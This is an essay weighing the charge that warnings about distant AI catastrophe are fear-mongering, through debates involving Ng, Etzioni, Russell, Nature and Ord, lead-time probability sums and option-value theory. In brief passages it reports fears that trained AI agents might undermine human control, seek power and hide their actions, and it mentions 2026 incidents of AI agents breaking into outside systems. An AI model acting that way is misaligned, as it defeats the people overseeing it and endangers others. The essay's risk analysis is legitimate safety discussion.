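# Is It Fear-Mongering to Warn of Distant AI Risks? The Case for Acting Before They Arrive

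## The charge of fear-mongering and the reply to it

Some researchers, philosophers and public figures hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe, and that this calls for action now. The worst risks they describe are existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sceptics answer that such warnings deserve little attention or action at present. One of their reasons is that the warnings are fear-mongering. Those who make this charge claim that the speaker wants to frighten people or serves his own interest, and that listeners may therefore set the warning aside.

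For much of its history, the charge of fear-mongering relied on the risk being distant, meaning that its cause did not yet exist or seemed many years away. Nobody had built the machines in question, and many researchers expected that nobody would for decades. Those who warn of such risks usually reply that researchers should anticipate the danger, and that societies should set limits on research and use before it arrives, because preparation takes time and some mistakes leave no chance to try again.

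### What the warnings are about

The core of the worry is older than most of the technology. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), describes checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener argued that a machine that learns can act in ways its designer did not foresee, and faster than people can follow, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory instructed to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener already complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" such dangers because they assumed a machine can only give back what somebody put into it. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems,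 named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to the human species, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Today's warnings mostly concern superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at almost everything. Developers shape current systems partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to invent one widely used version of it, fears that such training could give AI agents a reason to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what they are doing, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Making a system's goals match what people want is an unsolved problem called alignment. Christiano also fears that AI could do AI research and produce ever better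 AI researchers, which might leave people little time to find a mistake before they could no longer correct the system. Wiener's factory owner can start again after losing his money, but people who have lost control of a system more capable than themselves may not be able to.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Colonists there might be dying of pollution in hundreds of years, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years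 away, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively.

People who repeat Ng's line about Mars tend to remember the number of years and forget his technical reason. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015, and he pointed to machine translation as evidence. The systems had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. If he was right, anyone trying to make human-level AI safe in 2015 would have been working on a machine whose design nobody knew. This is a serious argument, but it does not apply to every kind of safety work. Wiener's question of how to state a purpose so that a machine pursues what people really want comes up with almost any algorithm.

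Ng also made the worry easier to dismiss by describing it in terms of evil and consciousness, neither of which Wiener's bottle factory has. He saw no way for the software of his day to "turn evil", and he said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentience or consciousness.

Over the next two years Ng softened and widened his position. He told a conference in San Francisco that he did not object to committees studying the danger but did not want to sit on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later Lynch (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI whitewashed the much more serious issue of job losses, which Silicon Valley ought to own up to. By then he had added to his comparison with Mars a complaint about misplaced attention and a suspicion about who benefits from the hype.

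### Etzioni's article and the answer to it

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who headed the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He criticized the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had popularized the subject, for relying on opinion surveys to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. Etzioni ran a small poll of his own, in which most respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed in a threat. He added that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

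Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had refuted a claim Bostrom never made, since Bostrom had written that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be near. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and then found that Etzioni counted this answer as disbelief in the danger. He and Dafoe wrote that a date 25 or more years away does not settle whether to prepare, and that anyone who thinks it does should also dismiss the catastrophic risks of climate change. They rejected the charge that the benefits of AI had been ignored, arguing that engineers who study how a reactor might melt down are not forgetting that it produces cheap electricity.

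They also cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, who on 11 September 1933 described the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One example cannot establish how often experts are wrong in this way, but it makes it hard to treat an expert's "not in our lifetime" as conclusive.

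The part of their reply most relevant to Ng was about the source of the danger. They said the danger comes from running an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when nobody can predict the result and perhaps nobody can reverse it. It "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness", they wrote. They credited Wiener with stating this problem clearly and said the field had still not solved it.

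Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the comparison with climate change. The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, and denied only that it was urgent. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a later article in which he proposed warning signs that human-level AI was near, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, and compared them to canaries in a coal mine. He also granted that some signs would come too late, such as a machine passing the full Turing test, in which a judge in conversation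 cannot tell machine from person.

### Nature's editorial and the answer to it

By the summer of 2023, officials in the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that serious discussion of actual risks, and action to contain them, would be.

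They gave two reasons, in a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre on the social consequences of AI. First, the picture of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which suits technology firms because it draws investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. Second, it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out. Both reasons concern the effects of talking about doomsday, and both could be correct even if the danger were real.

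*Nature* was once more sympathetic to such warnings. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that when a Washington think tank gave its mocking "Luddite award" to a group of "alarmists" that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, the journal's editors defended what they called "legitimate concerns".

The fullest answer to the 2023 editorial came from the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who had a professional stake in the question because each had held a leading post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), they first rejected the idea that people must choose between worrying about present harms and future ones, arguing that the two are often connected. Software designed to addict people to their devices, for example, may damage mental health now and leave a society less able to deal with every other threat later.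 Brauner and Chan made the same case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*. They argued that discussing one danger does not have to silence discussion of another, and that work on current problems could help prevent the extreme ones.

Price and Connelly's second complaint was about judgement. They wrote that anyone who dismisses a danger should weigh the consequences of being wrong, and that for a possible extinction these are so grave that the evidence for dismissal must be very strong. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, warned six months before the launch that the seals might fail, and on the eve of the launch in January 1986 they argued for hours against flying in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled", the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price and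 Connelly observed that when a warning is unwelcome, people with something to lose tend to attack the character and motives of whoever gives it, and that a good procedure filters out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

Price and Connelly acknowledged where their comparison fails. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that broke, and nobody has quite that connection to a machine that does not exist. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, was also "not launching tomorrow". They declined to say who was right about the danger, and argued only that the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out, which is a much weaker claim than that catastrophe is likely.

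### Five claims in one dismissal

Put side by side, these exchanges contain five separate claims, which sceptics often run together and sometimes fit into a single sentence.

1. The harm is far off. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, Etzioni of more than 25.
2. Nobody can do anything useful about it yet. This was Ng's stated reason for leaving the problem alone.
3. Attention to it takes attention or resources away from harm that AI does now. This is the distraction argument, and the 2023 editorial is its most prominent statement.
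4. People will have enough chances to stop a dangerous AI once the danger is visible. Etzioni's canaries are an example of this later-intervention argument.
5. Those who warn have bad motives.

The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* called "projections of distant-future disasters" a disservice to the public because they take the focus away from the present. Sceptics have attacked the motives behind such warnings more harshly than *Nature*'s editors did. In the World Economic Forum's *The RenAIssance* (2023), a defender of open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, wrote that the regulation then under discussion was meant to protect the profits of the largest firms, not to prevent "ludicrous" existential risks. Critics of the AI companies wrote in *Scientific American* that "existential risk" is itself a fearmongering term, which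 corporate laboratories use to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

The claims need separate treatment. Distance is a reason to wait only if useful work is impossible so far ahead, or if there will be enough time once the danger appears. The distraction argument does not depend on distance, since attention to a risk five years away can crowd out present harms as easily as attention to one fifty years away. A warning can be true even if the people giving it have bad motives. The accusations about motive and interest also disagree with one another. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of doomsday weakens the case for regulating technology firms, while the writer for the World Economic Forum thought that it gives those firms the regulation they want. Each could be right about some firm or some law, but neither supports the other.

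Some sceptics, including the World Economic Forum's writer, take the more radical view that the feared events are close to impossible. For them, the other claims hardly matter, and the remaining dispute is about what machines can do.

### Anticipating a risk and setting limits

The reply also has two parts, anticipating risks and setting limits, which are easier to separate than its proponents sometimes admit. Anticipating a risk means studying how the harm could come about and looking for protections. The argument for starting early rests on lead time, the time needed to find a protection and put it in place. If that may be longer than the time left, work should begin now, however far off the harm is. Setting limits means forbidding, delaying or attaching conditions to some research or uses. A few research posts cost little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but a ban on a line of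 research can cause large losses and affects people who never agreed that there was a danger.

A person can consistently accept the call to anticipate and reject the call for limits, and in 2015 that was a common position. That year the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed what prominent AI researchers had said in public about the risk. He found that the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both, and wrote that the leaders of the movement warning of the risk did too. By his account, both sides also thought that "a couple of bright people" should start on preliminary aspects of the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised this as agreement that hype is bad and research into potential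 risks is good.

Alexander chose the concerned researchers because they had made strong statements, so his review doesn't show how common their view was, and Krakovna's summary appeared on the site of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to reduce such risks. The review is still good evidence of what the best-known people on each side were asking for, and Ng's remark about committees fits it. The debate in 2015 was heated in large part because of its tone and the word "evil". The practical disagreement about research was small, and hardly anyone in Alexander's account wanted the kind of limits Joy had proposed.

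People can want limits on AI without having any interest in anticipating extinction. *Nature*'s editors called for action to contain the risks they considered real, and they objected to talk of doomsday partly because it made regulation harder to argue for.

### The dispute in late 2026

In 2016 Dafoe and Russell wrote that, as far as they knew, none of the leading figures who had pointed to the danger, including Wiener, had ever called superintelligent AI imminent. Ten years later, a new generation is warning that it may be very close. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI and said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A day or so earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, a rival AI company, warning that people who build AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of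 the decade", as reported in Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading researchers then backed a warning of possible human extinction.

Christiano's change of view is the most instructive because his timelines used to be longer. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier conversation with Patel, he gave what Patel called "relatively modest timelines" of 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he later told Patel that the world had moved from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to a pretty severe one within six to twelve months. His reasons include AI's fast progress at AI research and a series of incidents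 in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

His request has changed along with the date. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until security and oversight are good enough to let them stop later if they must. The truce that Alexander described in 2015 covered only research, so it offers no guidance on this kind of demand. Dafoe and Russell's case does not depend on Christiano's forecast. They argued that early work was worth doing even if superintelligence was decades away, so an uneventful 2027 would not weaken their argument.

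Sceptics have shifted too. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers with long experience of disputes over environmental catastrophe reject the habit of assigning a probability, or "p(doom)", to the end of the world. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But they grant that the technology brings real risks that developers and governments must account for, since software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage in the hands of a state or a criminal. They also report, without endorsing it, a new version of the claim about motives, that company leaders call for a slower pace to get relief from the enormous sums they have committed to the race. Their dispute with those who warn is about how a catastrophe would happen and what would prevent it, and does not rely on Ng's timescale of hundreds of years.

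## When work on a distant risk should begin

Ng treated distance as a reason to leave dangerous AI alone. In the best-known reply, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell asked in 2019 what people would do if they detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He thought governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long it takes to develop a way of stopping an asteroid. The time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives, so having fifty years is reassuring only if we know the work will take less than that.

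Russell also answered Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. The remark is persuasive partly because anyone is unlikely to try to send billions of people there, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This deals with the charge that the danger is fanciful, but it assumes that people already know enough to start preparing. Engineers could start on an air supply today because they know what people need to breathe, but Ng's complaint was that in 2015 nobody knew enough about human-level AI to start on anything.

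The asteroid is an easy case in other ways too. Astronomers can give the date, the impact is certain, and nobody loses anything if the asteroid misses. With AI there is no date, people disagree about whether a catastrophe will come at all, and the technology that might cause it is one that many people want. To cover AI as well as asteroids, the lead-time argument therefore needs more premises than Russell's example suggests:

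1. A grave harm may arrive, and nobody can say when.
2. A protection against it would take years to find and put in place, and nobody can say how many.
3. If the harm arrives before the protection, people cannot undo it afterwards.
4. Work done now would bring the protection closer.
5. That work costs little compared with the loss it might prevent.

If all five hold, work should begin as soon as there is a real chance that the years needed exceed the years left.

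Cryptographers already reason this way about quantum computers, which will break the public-key encryption in use today once somebody builds a large enough one. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations need to replace this encryption before such machines exist, and even sooner where a secret has to last. A spy can store an encrypted message now and read it when the machine arrives, so a hospital whose records must stay private for twenty years needs to replace its encryption twenty years before the first large quantum computer. Mosca had an easier case to make than people who warn about AI, because he could point to replacements that already looked viable, which showed that it was not too early to do useful work.

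### The chance of being late

Suppose work starts after s years and takes P years, and the danger arrives in A years. The protection is late if s + P is greater than A. For Russell's asteroid, A is a fixed number, but for AI it is a range of possible dates, and a planner needs to know how likely the danger is to arrive before s + P. Etzioni's "more than 25 years" does little to establish that likelihood, because someone whose best guess is 40 years can still see a fair chance that the danger arrives in 15.

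AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* provides figures for testing the rule. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and collaborators including Dafoe asked machine learning researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. They defined HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers gave it a 10 per cent chance within 15 years and a 50 per cent chance within 40. This example assumes that P is 20 years and that the probability rises in a straight line between those two points, by 1.6 percentage points a year.

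- If work starts at once, the chance of being late is the chance of HLMI within 20 years: 10 + (5 × 1.6) = 18 per cent.
- If work starts after ten years, it is the chance of HLMI within 30 years: 10 + (15 × 1.6) = 34 per cent.

Waiting ten years nearly doubles the chance of being late, although the median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence was more than 40 years away.

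With P still at 20 years, the result depends heavily on how the survey worded the question. Grace and Salvatier asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The second question produced later forecasts. The researchers also asked some people when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and those forecasts were later still. AI Impacts points out that this is odd, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

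| Median answers used | Late if work starts at once | Late if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: years until a 10% and a 50% chance | 18% | 34% |
| HLMI: chance within 20 and within 40 years | 10% | 20% |
| Every occupation: chance within 20 and within 50 years | 0.01% | about 1% |

A reader who trusts the bottom row can reasonably think there is time. Delay necessarily raises the chance of being late in every row, but the increase ranges from one to sixteen percentage points.

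The 20 years for P is a guess, and it matters as much as the wording. If a protection took five years, the top row would read about 3 per cent and 10 per cent, and if it took thirty, 34 and 50. The sum also puts the danger at the arrival of HLMI, but it may come later or earlier. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years of HLMI, and a 50 per cent chance within thirty. If the danger came only with those machines, there would be more time. But a machine may be able to do great damage long before it can do every job.

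The argument depends mostly on the assumption that P stays at 20 however long people wait. If ten years of general progress in the field cut the remaining work from twenty years to ten, then s + P would be 20 either way, and waiting would cause no delay. An early start therefore helps only if a year of work now saves more time than progress elsewhere would save anyway.

Being late is also not the same as suffering a catastrophe. To get from one to the other, multiply the extra chance of being late by the chance that HLMI turns out catastrophically, and then by the chance that the work would have prevented it. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Nobody has a measured figure for the chance that the work succeeds, so take 10 per cent for the sake of argument:

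(0.34 − 0.18) × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

If the whole field starts now rather than in ten years, the risk of catastrophe falls by an estimated 1 in 2,000 in the middle row of the table and about 1 in 20,000 in the bottom row. These estimates rely on the 5 per cent figure and share all its weaknesses. AI Impacts thought that figure worthy of special note but also warned that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". Respondents may also have assumed that somebody would do safety work in time, in which case 5 per cent is too low for a world where nobody has done it.

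### How unlikely a danger must be before people may ignore it

In their reply to *Nature*, Price and Connelly gave a rule for deciding whether a risk such as 1 in 1,250 is small enough to ignore safely: the more disastrous the failure would be, the more improbable it must be. They took their examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people have a duty to consider the consequences of error. Emergency rooms give heart traces and blood tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a failing heart is far worse than doing unnecessary tests. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse.

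A precaution that costs C and might avert a loss of L is worth taking if the chance that it averts the loss is greater than C divided by L. If the loss doubles, the chance needed to justify the precaution halves.

To show what a high standard looks like, Price and Connelly went back to the Space Shuttle. NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put it at about 1 in 100. Since the Shuttle carried seven people and AI may endanger eight billion, Price and Connelly wanted a safer comparison and chose commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year give roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. They suggested this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology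 that threatens the species, and the survey's 5 per cent is half a million times higher.

The aviation standard is of limited use for AI because it is a risk per flight, and AI has nothing that obviously corresponds to a flight. The unit could be one new system, one year of research or the whole development of the technology, and the standard changes enormously with the choice. Analysts can calculate the risk of flying from past crashes, but no record of past extinctions could show that a new technology meets a standard of 1 in 10 million. Someone who applied the standard strictly could never dismiss any imagined disaster. Price and Connelly are more convincing when they use it only to challenge the confidence of *Nature*'s editors.

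Douglas's examples also illustrate the difference between research and restrictions. Creating a few research posts in AI safety is like ordering a blood test, which a doctor does even when the chance of heart disease is small. Banning a line of research is closer to convicting someone, for which courts require much more proof.

People who plan for real asteroids have had to set numerical thresholds for action. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies prepare for impacts, works with an international network that issues the warnings. Under SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), the network should warn of any object larger than 10 metres whose chance of hitting Earth exceeds 1 per cent, a level SMPAG describe as a compromise "between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". Preparations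 on the ground should start when an object larger than 20 metres has a chance above 10 per cent of hitting within 20 years. Planning for a space mission should start much earlier, when an object larger than 50 metres has a chance above 1 per cent of hitting within 50 years, because several decades of warning leave time to send a spacecraft to study it first. Russell's asteroid, fifty years away when he wrote, would just have met the threshold for mission planning.

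So a respectable institution begins work on dangers that are fifty years off and 99 per cent likely never to happen. But at those odds SMPAG calls only for planning. Astronomers also get the odds by calculating an orbit, which anyone can check with another night's observation, and no comparable procedure exists for AI.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

People who want to hold back a new technology often argue that society should wait until it knows more, and so do people who want to hold back regulation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out when waiting has a value of its own, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The standard illustration in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* is a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, so an owner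 who keeps the forest for now still has both options.

Some invented figures show how this changes the decision. Clearing the forest brings 60 now and 60 later. Keeping it brings 10 now and, with equal probability, either 200 later, if it contains valuable genes, or nothing. An owner who must decide today compares 120 for clearing with an average of 110 for keeping, and clears. But suppose he can keep the forest for now, find out what it contains and then choose. He gets 10 at once. Later he either keeps a forest worth 200 or clears one without valuable genes for 60, which averages 130. His average total is 140, more than he would average by committing to either choice today.

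Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gave the general form. Let K be the later value of keeping and C the later value of clearing, and let E stand for the average over everything the owner might learn. The gain from learning before choosing is

E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]),

which in the forest is 130 − 100 = 30. It can never be negative, since an owner who chooses after learning can always make the choice he would have made before. Fisher showed that this is the same quantity as the value of a firm's option to postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product. He also stressed that the option is worth something only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If no information will arrive, there is no gain from delay.

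This reasoning can favour either side in a dispute about technology, depending on which step people cannot take back. If releasing a dangerous AI system is like clearing the forest, society should hold the system back until it knows more. According to the OECD, Justus Wesseler made this kind of case in 2000 for postponing genetically modified crops in Europe. If regulation is the irreversible step, because it commits money and effort that nobody can recover, governments should delay it. People often make that argument about global warming, where climate science is improving quickly and better controls may be possible later. The OECD answers that society also cannot reverse the warming that builds up while it waits.

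With AI, too, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. If a ten-year ban delays a treatment that AI would have helped to find, a sick person who dies without it has suffered an irreversible loss. Humanity would also suffer one if it lost control of AI. That second loss would be far larger, so anyone who gives it a real probability will usually conclude that option value favours holding back the technology. A sceptic who gives it almost no probability will use the same theory to conclude that regulation should wait. Option value can't settle that disagreement, but it gives both of them a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

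Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The forest's owner learns about its genes without cutting down the trees. But researchers learn much of what they know about AI by building it, so a ban on building it could also stop the learning that was meant to justify the delay. Slowing development, or banning release while allowing research, would preserve more of that learning.

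Option value may also be small. Erwin Bulte and colleagues estimated it in 2002 for tropical forests in Costa Rica. According to the OECD, they found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that this mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly. For AI, the corresponding questions would be how likely a catastrophe is and how large the benefits are, and people's estimates of those differ by factors of thousands.

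### The case for waiting

One of the best accounts of why people should put off work on a distant danger comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes the danger seriously. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published in July 2014, he wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". He imagined a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She made no error of reasoning, but she relied on luck more than she needed to. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

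Such a large difference could reverse the result of the worked example. If the difference were entirely in speed, researchers who started in ten years could finish in two years work that would take twenty if they started today. The protection would then be ready after twelve years instead of twenty, and the chance of it being late would be about 8 per cent instead of 18. Ord was estimating value, not speed, and some of the value he had in mind comes from avoiding wasted projects. But the calculation shows that starting early is not necessarily safer.

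The computer scientist Michael Littman made a similar point in a 2015 interview. He called serious study of the safety of human-level AI futile while nobody understood what such AI would be, and compared it to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". An airbag's design depends on facts about seats, speeds and steering wheels that nobody could have guessed before cars existed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism* and reply that the AI safety community has since produced a significant number of publications, many of them by Yampolskiy himself. This is a weak reply, since people can publish a great deal about a technology they don't yet understand. Their stronger argument is that AI systems are already in use, so safety researchers no longer have to begin without real systems to study.

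Sceptics can also attack the forecasts. The survey's median for a 20-year horizon was either 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. An 18 per cent figure based on such answers is hardly a measurement, and it would be foolish to base an expensive policy on it.

But weak forecasts do not favour late dates over early ones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave an even chance that AI will transform the world by 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He compared a minister who picks the most convenient date in such a range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not. Ord thought the uncertainty would probably last until the events arrived, when only the crudest responses would still be possible.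 *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among common mistakes.

Ord's reply works only for people who have some reason to think that an early date is possible. Volcanologists have such a reason because volcanoes are known to erupt. Not knowing when something will happen is not by itself a reason to prepare for it. If it were, people would have to prepare for everything they could imagine.

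Philosophers call the objection from tiny probabilities Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has positive expected value. Similarly, if people may multiply any small chance of extinction by the value of all future generations, almost any precaution seems justified, even against a danger somebody has just made up.

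The newsletter Future Matters summarises a reply by Gregory Lewis, who listed probabilities as low as one in a million that societies already take seriously, in areas such as aviation safety and asteroid defence. By that standard, even the 1 in 20,000 in the bottom row of the table is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. An individual researcher's effect is closer to them. If a thousand people share the work that lowers the risk by 1 in 1,250, each lowers it by about 1 in a million on average. Voters have a similarly small chance of changing an election, and few people think this makes voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

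The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell added that the strength of the evidence behind a probability may be what matters. He said people should always take account of a well-supported probability, however small, such as the chance of casting the deciding vote in a large electorate. His point helps with voting but makes the case of AI harder, because the probability estimates for AI, though not especially small, are poorly supported. Multiplying them by larger stakes does not make them better supported.

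The lead-time argument does not depend on future generations. Among the eight billion people alive now, a 1 in 1,250 reduction in the chance of extinction is worth 6.4 million lives on average, and a 1 in 20,000 reduction is worth 400,000. Some people who study existential risk have argued against the largest estimates of the value of reducing it. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) described a simple and natural model in which that value is large but not overwhelming. The philosopher David Thorstad noticed a tension between two common claims, that the risk is high and that the future is vast, because a species that runs a high risk every century should not expect to last long. His objection loses its force if the risk falls close to zero after a few dangerous centuries, as Ord and several others believe it will.

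### Which tasks gain from an early start

Ord thought in 2014 that the value of an hour's work depends on the kind of work. He did not conclude that people should wait, and he described four kinds of work that are worth more when done early.

Course setting means finding the right direction and turning towards it. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong danger, each year it waits to change course adds to the number it has to retrain. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as an education or a better-run organisation. The sooner these gains come, the longer they help. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or persuading other people to join. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warned that very fast growth might change the movement's values or cause it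 to collapse.

Serial depth is the consideration most like the lead-time argument. Some research may have to go through a long series of stages, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If so, it is very hard to make up for a late start with money. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he could not say how far ahead a long chain of research would need to begin. This doubt matters because a P of 20 years is most plausible if the work consists of stages that nobody can hurry.

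Ord thought people should mostly leave specific technical research until later, but that some has to come early, either to find out whether the danger is credible or to make the subject respectable enough for academics to enter it. A reader of the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it was cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, stressed the second reason. He argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. He added that concrete work can teach researchers things that theorising would not.

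When Ord wrote, experts in a survey had estimated an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them had estimated the same chance by 2050. He therefore suggested spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and later decades on specific research. That first decade ended in 2024, so his essay is no longer a reason to put off technical work. In 2026 he also gave a reason to do it sooner: fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each of them can achieve more.

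In his later essay, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The project therefore keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He had once decided there was no time left for another book, but he now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. A slow project can be worth starting even when it may well be too late, provided it would achieve enough if there were time.

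In planetary defence, early work can be useful without predicting the particular threat. Nuth (2025), in *Rapid Response to an Impact Threat*, compares two ways of preparing for an asteroid that nobody has found yet. If engineers have only designed the spacecraft, several years will pass between the decision to go and the first launch. If they have already built, tested and stored it, it could launch within three to six months. This early work shortens P whichever asteroid turns up.

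### Work that has a product

The worked example assumed a 10 per cent chance that the work succeeds. If that chance were zero, the result of the multiplication would also be zero, however early the danger might arrive and however many people it might kill. The lead-time argument therefore depends above all on its fourth premise, that work done now brings a protection closer, which Ng denied. To answer him, those who warn have to name something that the work will produce, rather than predict a larger catastrophe or an earlier date.

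Early work on a distant risk can be useful even if it doesn't produce a finished protection. Training researchers and gathering evidence about whether the danger is real would make the remaining work shorter or better aimed. Building institutions would also help, and because it is slow and doesn't require anyone to know how the dangerous system will work, it can start early. Price and Connelly observed that when engineers warned about the Challenger, there were bodies with the authority to assess the advice, even though they failed, whereas in 2023 nobody had yet built such bodies for AI. Even Littman, who objected to designing specific safety mechanisms, said that raising awareness and scoping out possibilities was fine. His objection was much narrower than Ng's.

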